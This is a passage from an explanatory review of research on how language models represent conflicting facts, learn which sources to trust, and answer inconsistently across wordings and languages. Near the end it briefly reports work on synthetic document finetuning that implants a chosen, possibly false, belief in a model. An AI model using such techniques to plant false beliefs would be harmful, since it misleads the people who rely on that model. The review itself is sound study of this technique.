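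For each job, they compared a plain question, "Who is the head coach of ...?", with a dated version that began with "As of" and a date after the job changed hands. A case counted as a conflict if the model gave the older name the higher probability on the plain question and the newer name the higher probability on the dated one. To exclude guesses, they kept only cases where the newer name's probability on the dated question averaged at least about 5% per token. Between 4% and 10% of the cases that passed this filter were conflicts.

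Adding the date in a different form, "In" followed by the date, produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases. Part of this success is expected, because a case counted as a conflict only if one dated wording had already worked. But the result shows that many outdated answers come from models that also have the newer fact, so a wrong answer about a president is poor evidence of what such a model's weights contain.

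When a second prompt from Hossain and colleagues told the models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, the models gave the newer name in only 15% to 42% of cases. A date in the prompt picks out one of the two answers directly, but this instruction comes closer to requiring a comparison because the model has to work out which answer is more recent. The low rates would fit a model that stores each name with its own dates and never compares the two. But models without chatbot training are bad at following instructions of any kind, which could also explain the result, so it would be worth repeating the test with chatbots.

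Activation patching gave similar results to the dated prompts. When the researchers copied the last token's activations from the dated question into the plain one at the best single layer, the answer switched in 72% to 85% of cases. The best layers were near the end of each network, such as layer 23 of 28 in both Qwen models. Nearby layers worked almost as well, so the researchers describe an upper region of the network rather than a single layer.

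They also averaged the change in activations that a date produces and added it to the activations for the plain question. This switched 29% to 62% of answers, depending on the model, while a random change of the same size switched 18% to 31%. The direction of the change therefore matters, but more in some models than in others. The figures were 62% and 18% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but 29% and 24% in Mistral 7B, which is hardly a difference. The random change switched nearly a quarter of Mistral's answers, which also suggests that many of these preferences were weak to begin with.

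The last experiment bears most directly on whether the conflict itself is represented. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the activations for the plain question, whether the case was a conflict. They report its performance as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen conflict a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. A perfect probe would score 1 and random guessing 0.5. The scores for the four models were 0.47, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.66.

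| Model | Conflicts in the test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 0.60 |

With 32 conflicts among 1,337 test cases, a probe that only guessed would usually score between 0.40 and 0.60. The scores for the two Qwen models are therefore compatible with no signal, while luck is unlikely to explain those for Mistral and Llama. But a weak signal could still come from a shortcut. In Mistral, the probe gave false alarms for 29% of the questions about heads of state and 26% of those about chief executives, compared with 6% to 13% for the other types of question. Those two jobs had the highest rates of conflict, so the probe may largely have learned to recognise the type of job.

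Such numbers can easily mislead. In an earlier version of the test, Hossain and colleagues let the same country or company appear in both the training and test data, and every AUROC was 0.03 to 0.13 higher. The difference came mostly from the probe recognising subjects from its training data.

This near-failure is weaker evidence against a representation of conflict than it seems. All 8,746 cases involve a job that changed hands, so for nearly all of them, both names must have appeared in the training data of many models. If both names are in the weights and the newer one wins, the case doesn't count as a conflict under this definition. The probe therefore had to separate cases where the older name wins from a mix of cases where the newer name wins and cases the model had learned little about. A signal that meant "there are two answers here" would be active whichever name won, so it would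 score poorly. A test for that signal would compare jobs that changed hands with equally well-known jobs that didn't.

### Measuring disagreement without opening the model

It would be convenient to detect conflicts from a model's answers alone, particularly for commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see. The most popular attempt uses semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. If group *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the semantic entropy is

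*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

With the natural logarithm the unit is called a nat. One group with all the probability gives zero, and three equally likely groups give ln 3, or 1.10. For a model that matches the frequencies in the radio corpus,

*H* = −(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.15 ln 0.15) ≈ 0.31 + 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.94 nats.

This equals the frequency-matching model's average training penalty of 0.94, because that penalty is the entropy of the names in the corpus.

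Grouping answers by meaning matters a lot. Suppose the 60% for Marconi is split equally among "Marconi", "Guglielmo Marconi" and "It was Marconi". Counting these as different answers would raise the entropy to about 1.60, even though the total probability of Marconi hasn't changed.

Ignorance can produce the same figure. A model asked who invented the Brandt coupling, a device that doesn't exist, might answer "Brandt" 60% of the time, because devices are often named after their inventors, "Siemens" 25% and "Westinghouse" 15%. The entropy is again 0.94 nats. Entropy is calculated only from the probabilities, so it is the same whether they come from a hundred conflicting documents or from none.

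Small samples add to the problem. With ten answers, the number Marjanović and colleagues used, there is about a one-in-five chance that Tesla never comes up (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20).

Hints about the source might help to tell a dispute from ignorance. In the earlier radio calculation, one hint of a Russian author raised Popov's probability to 66% and two raised it to 81%. Semantic entropy fell from 0.94 to 0.81 and then to 0.58, because the hints separate the groups who disagree. Adding a date to a question about who is president has much the same effect. But hints change guesses too. A mention of St Petersburg would probably make a model guess a Russian inventor for the Brandt coupling. If the hints lead a model to name Popov across many wordings, but its guesses about the coupling vary between Russian engineers, the radio question is more likely to reflect a real dispute. This test would work less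 well if a model always made the same guess.

### Facts that change and facts in dispute

Marjanović and colleagues tested semantic entropy on real conflicts. They collected 5,689 questions about static, changing and disputable facts. Static facts had no recorded edits on Wikidata. Changing facts had between 2 and 23, and the researchers used the number of edits as a rough measure of how often the answer had changed. Disputable facts came from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where one editor had replaced a word and another had restored the original, so each question has two rival answers.

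An edit war isn't always a dispute about facts, so vandalism and synonyms were removed and people checked the rest. The checkers' agreement was only moderate (0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so some of these questions may involve a plain error or a difference in wording.

Three chatbots with 7 billion weights each first answered the questions with no document. They then answered again with an added passage that supported a particular answer. The last three rows of the table give the percentage of cases in which a model switched from its own answer to the one the passage supported.

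| Measure | Model | Static | Changing | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no document (%) | Llama 2 | 13.1 | 10.4 | – |
| | Mistral | 9.0 | 7.2 | – |
| | Qwen2 | 12.4 | 8.7 | – |
| Semantic entropy with no document | Llama 2 | 17.71 | 17.35 | 18.97 |
| | Mistral | 11.49 | 11.74 | 12.42 |
| | Qwen2 | 10.43 | 11.09 | 10.40 |
| Adopted the document's answer (%) | Llama 2 | 78.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
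| | Mistral | 70.5 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 61.5 | 44.8 | 59.5 |

Marjanović and colleagues expected higher entropy for changing and disputable facts, and they conclude that models show more internal conflict on them. The entropy figures support this only weakly. Mistral's entropy follows the expected order, but Llama 2's is lowest for changing facts, and Qwen2's is lowest for disputable ones, though barely. If semantic entropy were a good measure of conflict, facts this different in kind ought to produce a clearer pattern.

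Low accuracy on the static questions may explain why they don't. With no document, the models got only about one in ten right. Most of the questions are about obscure things, and when a model gives varied answers about an obscure static fact, it's usually because it hasn't learned the fact. The static group was supposed to show entropy without conflict, but its entropy mainly reflects this lack of knowledge.

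The size of the figures is another reason for caution. They are far above the 0.94 for radio because Marjanović and colleagues used a different estimate, which averages −ln *p* over the groups without weighting common answers more heavily. For radio it would give about 1.26. They also calculated *p* from the probability of every token in an answer, and a full sentence has a tiny probability even if its meaning is the obvious one. A model that gives long answers can therefore get a high figure without being undecided. This may partly explain why Llama 2 scores so much higher than the others, although the researchers attribute the difference to more conflict.

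When given a document, all three models adopted its answer most often for static facts. One might expect the opposite, since a model that has learned two rival answers, such as the names of two presidents, should be easy to push towards either. Marjanović and colleagues also counted how often a model kept its own answer against the document, and every model did this more often for changing and disputable facts than for static ones. Llama 2 did so in 9.4% of cases for both changing and disputable facts, and in 6.2% for static facts.

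Among changing facts, the number of edits was the best single predictor of how much a document changed Llama 2's answers. Answers changed less for facts with more edits (a correlation of −0.27). The subject's fame was only weakly correlated with the amount of change (0.10), and semantic entropy was not correlated with it (0.003). So the model's behavior does reflect a fact's history, in a way that semantic entropy doesn't measure. This might be because the weights hold several well-established answers, each of which makes the model less likely to adopt the new one. Or frequently edited facts might just appear in more training texts, which page views measure imperfectly. All the measured factors together explained only about 14% of the variation.

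### What a failure to find something in a small model shows

None of these experiments found a signal for conflict between training texts. How strongly this suggests that no such signal exists depends on whether the methods would have detected one. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, describes how researchers commonly read a probe's low accuracy as a sign that a property isn't in the activations. But the property could be in another layer, or in a form the probe can't read. Hossain and colleagues trained their probe on only the layer where patching worked best, and Shai and colleagues found some of the structure they reported only by combining all of a network's layers.

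One remedy is to check the method on a conflict that the model certainly has access to, such as one of the conflicts in the prompt that Yang and colleagues could detect. If the same kind of probe worked on two contradictory biographies in the prompt but failed when they were only in the training data, the failure would be much more informative. It would suggest that the model can register a contradiction between texts in its prompt but doesn't do so for texts it was trained on.

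Model size also matters. A general rule about incompatible claims would help predict text about many different disputes, so a model with more capacity and more varied training is more likely to develop one. The largest model in the experiments by Pham, Hossain and Marjanović and their colleagues has 8 billion weights, and the best current models are much larger. The clock-arithmetic network needed thousands of passes through its data to learn its rule. Pham and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL for 40 passes through 3,000 biographies, none of which mentions a disagreement. Learning two universities for each person was enough to predict that text well, and nothing in the text rewarded representing the conflict between them.

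The small models gave outdated answers, became uncertain in their last layers, and switched between answers when researchers changed a few attention heads, all without any detectable sign that they represented a contradiction. So seeing the same things in a larger model isn't evidence that it represents one.

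## Whether training teaches models which sources to trust

A model could learn which sources to trust without registering any particular contradiction. If one source's claims usually fit the rest of the training text and another's usually don't, a model would predict other documents better if it learned more from the first source's next claim than from the second's. Joshi and colleagues trained an arithmetic network that did something similar. It predicted correct answers for reliable authors even with symbols it had never seen those authors use, but its prompt included the author's name. People who ask a chatbot who invented radio rarely name a source, so a source's record can only help if it affected how much the model learned from that source during training.

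Ordinary training text makes it hard for a model to learn which sources to trust. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark for language models, points out that developers train models on documents without source labels, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Some experiments therefore add artificial source labels, and others vary the style of the documents.

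### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, labelled each of two sources with a simple tag, a random string of six characters. They also replaced most of the names in a list of 4,000 famous people with aliases, which were random strings too. A definition joined a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. Separate documents contained questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

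One tag marked reliable definitions, where the answers about the alias were true of the person in the definition, and the other marked definitions that were always wrong. For example, if a wrong definition gave "abc" as an alias for Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else, such as a person who lived in the UK.

In the first stage of training, Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, went through definitions and answers of both kinds 20 times. A careful reader of this text would notice that only one tag goes with definitions that help to predict the answers. In the second stage, the model went 10 times through definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but saw no questions about those aliases. The researchers asked it those questions after this training.

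The model answered better when the new alias's definition had the reliable tag. The second stage didn't reward this difference, because it contained no answers to predict, and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well. The effect was small but persisted over 20 repetitions with fresh random strings. It was larger on direct questions about which name an alias stood for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on one set of documents changed how the model learned from the next set.

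The effect doesn't require earlier knowledge about sources. It appeared weakly in a tiny model that started from random weights and learned only about numbers, and also in an image classifier. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion weights and was stronger in larger models.

One result is hard to describe as trust. In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that was new to the model. A reader would presumably trust an unknown source less than a reliable one and more than an unreliable one. But on questions about the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues aren't sure why. Perhaps the long first stage had tied both old tags to particular names, which made new names harder to learn after either tag. When they merged the two stages into one, the reliable tag did best. The two-stage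 experiment therefore shows that the model learned less from the unreliable tag, but not that it gave the reliable tag extra trust because of its record.

That experiment gave each alias only one definition, so it didn't test conflicting claims. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports an experiment that did. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described the behaviour of each of 60 invented chatbots differently. For 40 of them, the training text also included examples of the chatbot's behaviour, which matched one source or the other. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, then had to recall what the other 20 chatbots did.

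| Share of examples that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. With evenly matched sources the score should be about 50%, and 60% isn't far above that given how much the runs varied. In the other three conditions, the model clearly used the sources' record on 40 chatbots to choose between rival descriptions of the rest. The scores don't show how strongly it preferred TechNews, because a model that preferred TechNews only slightly each time could also score 100% if it always gave its likeliest answer. The task also tested only whether the model recalled a description, and early experiments where it had to behave as the more reliable source described were inconclusive.

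### How a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which are compatible. The first is about gradients. For any piece of text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one number for each weight, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the penalty on that text. A change that helps with one text may also help with another. If **d** is the gradient for a definition and **q** the gradient for a question about the same alias, a small training step of size *η* on the definition reduces the penalty on the question by about

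*η* |**d**| |**q**| cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. When cos *θ* is 0.2, learning the definition helps with the question twice as much as when it is 0.1 (for gradients of the same length). When it is zero, the definition doesn't help at all.

The researchers measured this cosine for the second-stage aliases during the first stage, before the model had trained on any text about them. The cosine was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so the first stage had already adjusted the weights in a way that would let the model learn more about the answers from a definition with that tag.

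It is less clear why training does this. Models usually update their weights after each small random batch of documents, and earlier theoretical work suggests that this favours weights for which the gradients of different batches agree. Making a definition's gradient agree with those of its questions does less harm if the definition is correct. If this is the cause, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and the effect practically disappeared when each batch held the whole dataset. But the models trained with large batches also learned everything else less well, so this test doesn't settle whether gradient agreement is the cause.

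The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store both kinds of definition, in slightly different ways, and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers a question. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations during questions about an alias to predict which tag the alias's definition had. When definitions followed the standard order of tag, alias and name, the probes failed and couldn't even detect whether the alias had a definition. When the alias came before the tag, the probes succeeded, probably because the model had to predict the tag from the alias during training and so learned to link them.

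A failed probe is weak evidence, but this one suggests that the model doesn't check a claim's source when it answers. The source's reliability may instead affect how much the model learns from it during training. The model could then favour a more reliable source's claims without storing which source made them. If the same thing happened with the dispute over who invented radio, a model could favour Marconi because English documents had been more reliable, yet be unable to identify who credits Popov.

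Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest thinking of the tags as words the model has learned, one meaning roughly "is" and the other "is not". They consider this a useful interpretation but not an explanation, since it wouldn't have predicted the result. One of their controls shows how poorly models can learn from a denial in plain English. They skipped the first stage and used the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on names, but not when tested on facts such as the country where the person lived.

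### Newspapers, novels and spelling

The style of a text is a vaguer clue to its reliability than a random tag, which is easy to recognise. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models prefer some styles before anyone trains them to. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two incompatible sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. For each person, they wrote five short biographies in the style of a newspaper using one set of facts, and five in the style of a novel, with phrases such as "Once upon a time", using the other. They trained Llama 2 7B on both, then compared the probabilities it gave to two short sentences, one stating the newspaper's version of a fact and the other the novel's.

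The preference score is the percentage of such pairs in which the first style's version got the higher probability, so 50% means no preference. Newspapers beat novels with a score of 63.9%. In a similar comparison, biographies with correct spelling beat biographies with errors such as "hiyer edukashun" with a score of 59.5%. Newspapers and scientific reports were about equal at 50.3%, and both beat social media posts. These effects are moderate. The score also doesn't measure how much more probable the winning version was, so 63.9% could come from many narrow wins.

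The model might have favoured newspapers only because their text resembled the test sentences, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with test sentences in the style of a novel. The model still favoured newspapers. The table gives the scores for each type of fact.

| Comparison | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Subject | Employer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels, plain test sentences | 80.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 63.9 |
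| Newspapers over novels, novel-style test sentences | 57.0 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 83.5 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Good over poor spelling | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 59.5 |

The average preference for newspapers over novels hardly changed, but some individual scores changed a lot. The score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, and the score for subjects rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. A general distrust of novels should affect all the facts to a similar degree, whatever the test sentence looks like. The uneven scores suggest that the preference depends partly on the wording of particular sentences.

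Ease of learning could also explain the preference. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicts, it learned faster and ended up more accurate with newspapers and scientific reports than with the other styles. Newspaper prose might state facts more directly, and misspelled words break into unusual tokens. The preference therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model learned which sources are reliable.

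The preference for newspapers over social media seems to be common. Pythia 6.9B chose newspapers 77.3% of the time, and two Chinese models, tested on Chinese text, did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. But these comparisons don't show where it comes from.

### Agreement with the majority

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour styles whose claims tend to agree with other texts. They first tested this with invented newspapers, which the model couldn't have known about. Some biographies began "According to" and the name of a newspaper from either group A or group B, and the two groups always disagreed about a person. For some people, extra biographies with no source supported one side or the other. The researchers tested the model on the remaining people, who had only one biography from each group.

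The model came to prefer group A's claims about the remaining people as well when the extra biographies mostly supported group A, but it showed almost no preference when they supported the two groups equally often. Similar training worked when the sources differed only in whether an invented newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model could use cues other than a familiar name. At a ratio of nine to one, the preference grew with each pass through the data and levelled off at about the tenth.

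The researchers then tried to undo the preference for newspapers by adding biographies. When the added biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference disappeared. When nine in ten supported the novels, the model preferred the novels. This is better evidence of learned trust than the original 63.9%, because newspaper prose being easier to read can't explain why the model switched to the novels when most of the added biographies supported them. It doesn't prove that models acquired the original preference this way, and Li and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on the much larger body of text that models learn from first.

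Learning from agreement is reasonable if the other texts are mostly right and their authors worked independently, but it can go wrong when one side of a dispute has more documents than the other. In the radio corpus, 56 of the 70 English documents (80%) give the majority's answer, Marconi, but only 4 of the 30 Russian documents (13%) do. A model that judged sources by agreement with the majority would rate the Russian ones as very unreliable, and might discount them on other subjects too. They would be rated low because their side has fewer documents, and nothing in the corpus shows that Russian historians are more careless.

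### Whether correct answers have an advantage

Agreement would be a better guide if training favored true answers even when false ones were equally common. Krestnikov's experiments test this with mathematics problems whose correct and incorrect solutions appeared equally often, in the same format and with no source attached. The experiments also show that a common way of measuring preferences can easily mislead.

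Most earlier work compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the correct one gets the higher probability. A model with no preference for correct answers can score 100% on this test. Suppose the correct answer appears half the time in the training data, and the model gives it a matching probability of 50%. If there are 12 possible wrong answers, about the average in one of Krestnikov's datasets, and the model can't predict which will appear, it gives each about 4%. The correct answer is then more probable than any single wrong one.

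To avoid this, Krestnikov adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong answer *i*))

For the model in the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, however many wrong answers there are. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In the model with 86 million weights, the correct solution beat a single wrong one in 87.4% of pairs, but its share was 59.0%. In smaller models, it beat a wrong one in 72% to 89% of pairs, but its share was below 50%. These shares are low partly because very small models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training.

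Li and colleagues' scores are also pairwise, but they are less prone to this problem because each fact had only one version in each style.

The new measure led Krestnikov to withdraw an earlier interpretation, that models favour correct answers because a correct rule describes the data more briefly than a mass of errors does. The main evidence for it came from replacing one false rule with two and picking one of them at random for each problem. This raised the correct solution's pairwise score from 47% to 79%, apparently because two rules and the choice between them take more space to store. But the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. The second rule had split the probability of a wrong answer between two answers without making the correct one more likely.

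A second experiment varied the number of constants in a single false rule from 1 to 64. If models preferred shorter descriptions, the correct share should have risen with the number of constants. In the largest model in that experiment, it fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that the preference appears at every model size and that models choose the correct solution less often than chance when errors are consistent. Differences in answer length explain the below-chance result.

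Correct answers still have a modest advantage over unpredictable errors but none over most consistent ones. In a further test, the wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, so the model could learn which wrong answer to expect. In models with 418 million to 3 billion weights, the correct share was 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were random. But the models still assigned more probability to the correct solution than to the particular wrong answer in the training text, so the lower share might only mean that they were less sure of the correct one.

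Mathematics is a favourable case for learning truth because a single rule connects thousands of correct answers, whereas no rule connects facts such as who invented radio and who invented the aeroplane. In a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the originals in only 46% to 49% of pairs. So if a model can judge sources only by whether they agree with each other, sources that all repeat the same mistakes can look as reliable as sources that are right.

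### Traces of when a model learned something

Trusting newer claims over older ones would help with facts that change, and a model's activations contain information about training order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people with aliases, one set after another. They then recorded its activations during a new kind of question about each alias. When they averaged the activations for each set and plotted the averages along a suitable direction, the six points lay in training order.

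A probe could tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, a new probe was still right about 63% of the time, even though nothing in that training rewarded keeping the sets apart. When the researchers mixed the sets from the start, probes did no better than chance.

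When the researchers trained the model on an early set again, that set moved to the most recent end of the line, so the signal doesn't record when the model was first trained on an alias. Extra training on a set also moved it towards that end. The probe's accuracy doesn't seem to come only from differences in the model's confidence or the size of its activations, because it remained far above chance after the researchers balanced the sets for six measures of activation and, separately, for seven measures related to confidence.

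A model can also learn to report this information. The researchers took a model trained on two sets in sequence and trained it further to say which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time for aliases it hadn't been asked about during this extra training. The researchers don't claim that a model uses the information without such training.

The result most relevant to conflicts is weaker. When the researchers put every person in both of two stages, with different questions in each, probes for the stage in which a particular question had appeared were only about 60% accurate, and mixed training removed the signal completely. A model choosing between an old and a new answer about the same country would need this kind of information, because it would have seen the country's name throughout training. The researchers leave contradictory statements from different stages to future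 work.

Training order is also a poor guide to the age of ordinary text. If developers shuffle their documents, a page from 2012 can easily come after one from 2026. Order would be more useful when developers update a finished model with recent documents, since what the model learned last would then usually be newer. But a model that relied on order could also prefer a mistake just because it learned the mistake later.

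### Weighing evidence or following cues

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains the experiment with random tags as inference to the best explanation. In this account, the model infers that a source is reliable because some of its claims have true consequences. This suggests that the model weighs evidence, but the same results could come from a habit of learning more from text that follows certain strings or is written in certain styles, because such text agreed with other training text in the past.

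The two descriptions overlap, because a cue that has accompanied agreement is some evidence of reliability. People also use cues such as good spelling, often without thinking about why. Li and colleagues' reversal shows that a model's response to a style can change when the style's record does, as one would want from a model that weighs evidence. The two descriptions differ when a cue conflicts with better evidence.

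One such case comes from the experiment with random tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the reliable tag marked true definitions and the unreliable tag marked false ones in the first stage. When both tags did so 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's few false definitions more than the unreliable tag's few true ones. Yet for each false definition, the training text included five answers about the same alias that didn't fit the person named. A reader who learned that abc was Socrates and then read that abc lived in the UK would at least doubt the definition. The model seems to have given the tag more weight than evidence about the individual claim, although it may also have been bad at inferring who someone was from five separate answers.

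In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen3 model on multiple-choice questions with an annotation beside one option. The more often the annotation marked the correct option in training, the more the model followed it afterwards. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 81% to 87% when the annotation had been right half the time, but only 32% to 41% when it had been more reliable. Training with a very reliable source can therefore lead a model to stop checking, at least if following the source is easier to learn than solving the problem.

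Grouping a source's documents may help a model more than knowing the source's name. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models with up to 8 billion weights learned more efficiently when each document's text began with its web address. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source, which doesn't require addresses a person would recognise. Grouping would help a model keep track of how accurate a source has been, but it would help just as much with predicting which words the source tends to use.

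Prompts that name sources offer another test, although they show how a model uses a source when it answers, not how much it learned from that source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or event, each attributed to an invented source. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Since a source adds no evidence by repeating itself, this behaviour seems closer to counting claims than to weighing evidence.

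Models can also be better at judging sources than at using those judgments. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then measured how far each model changed its answer when told that a real news site had given a different number. The size of the change had almost no correlation with the site's reliability (about 0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were better at accepting numbers that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at taking account of a site's reliability.

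When a prompt told the models to rate each site before reconsidering, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with a combined score from several published rating systems. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the combined score. So the models had some information about which sites were reliable, and partly used it when prompted to rate them. These results may differ from Schuster and colleagues' because a government agency and a social media user are easier to rank than two news sites. The models in that study also had to choose between two claims about invented subjects, so they had little besides the source to base the choice on.

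A model isn't prompted to rate a document while it trains on it. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that even clear warnings that the documents were false weakened the implanted belief only when the claim was egregiously false.

Invented newspapers could provide a fairer test of whether a model weighs its training evidence. Suppose the training text establishes that one newspaper is right 90% of the time and several others are right 70% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. A claim reported only by the best newspaper has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. If two of the weaker newspapers independently contradict it, their combined odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so the model should still believe the best newspaper. If three do, their combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7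 to 1, so the model should believe the weaker newspapers instead.

A separate document could then reveal that two of the three newspapers reprint the third. Their agreement would count as one report, with odds of 7 to 3, so the model should again favour the best newspaper's answer. All this information would be in the training text, and the test question would mention no newspapers. A model that had only learned to favour one newspaper's name would give that newspaper's answer every time, while a model that counted documents would give the answer shared by the three, whether or not they were copies.

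## Whether a model trained on contradictions holds one belief or several

A model could learn which sources to trust and still credit Marconi with inventing radio in one conversation and Popov in the next. It might hold one view and adapt its answer to whoever is asking, or hold two views that different questions bring out. It might also be unsure and pick a name at random each time. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers.

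### Checks for consistency

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) calls a model coherent if the statements it rates as highly probable are compatible with each other, and complete if it also gives a high probability to whatever follows from them. Human beliefs meet these standards only approximately.

The simplest check is to rephrase a question. A model that answers "Who invented radio?" with Marconi should give the same answer to "Whose invention was radio?" The probabilities it gives to a claim and its denial should add up to one, and anything that follows from a claim should be at least as probable as the claim. A model that gives 60% to "Marconi sent the first radio message" should therefore give at least 60% to "an Italian sent the first radio message" and at most 40% to "Popov sent the first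 radio message". Translating a question is like rephrasing it, but also changes which training texts the question resembles.

A model can give two different answers without failing any of these checks. A model that matches the frequencies in the radio corpus would name different people in about 56% of pairs of answers, even though its probabilities never change. Probabilities that shift with the wording would be better evidence of more than one belief, for example if Marconi got 60% with one wording and 20% with another. Researchers have to sample each wording many times to see this shift. Semantic entropy wouldn't reveal it, because researchers calculate it for one question at a time.

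### Radio in twelve languages

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, ran the language check on radio and 20 other disputed inventions and discoveries. They asked 11 models in 12 languages, collected about 75,900 answers, and used other models to record whom each answer named. Answers about radio named Popov 85% of the time in Russian and 48% in the other languages, while nearly all of them named Marconi, whatever the language. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian pioneer of flight, was named in 81% of answers in Portuguese and 66% in other languages, while almost all answers named the Wright brothers. Longer answers don't explain the extra mentions, because answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the rest.

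However, an answer can name someone without crediting them. About 78% of the answers about radio presented the question as open, and fewer than 1% gave a single name as settled fact. An English answer that discusses Marconi and Tesla leaves out part of the dispute, but it doesn't contradict a Russian answer that discusses Marconi and Popov.

Territorial disputes make for a stricter check. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question has fixed options, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco, and appears in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. For territories with one clear controlling country, they measured how often a model named that country in its own language (*C*) and in its rivals' languages (*N*). Their measure of bias is

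100 × (*C* − *N*) / *N*,

which is zero if the language makes no difference on average. They tried several instructions on GPT-4, then among the most capable models.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | *C* (%) | *N* (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest country | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10.2 |
| Answer as a citizen of the country that speaks the language | 80.6 | 60.3 | 33.8 |

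The bias was 94 in BLOOM, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and 37 in a version trained to follow instructions.

Newer models still answer differently in different languages, but their overall position doesn't always change. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones gives a balance between −100 and 100, where negative numbers favour Ukraine. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The models' pooled ratings favoured Ukraine in every language, though by very different amounts. The figure for Sango may partly reflect poor comprehension,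 because little written text exists in Sango and a model that misunderstands a statement may give it a middling rating. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the figure for Russian, which has plenty of written text.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports something similar for political questionnaires in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, but models told to answer as left-wing libertarians stayed closer to that position than to right-wing authoritarianism. The models seem more likely to have one representation of political positions, which language shifts slightly, than a separate one for each language.

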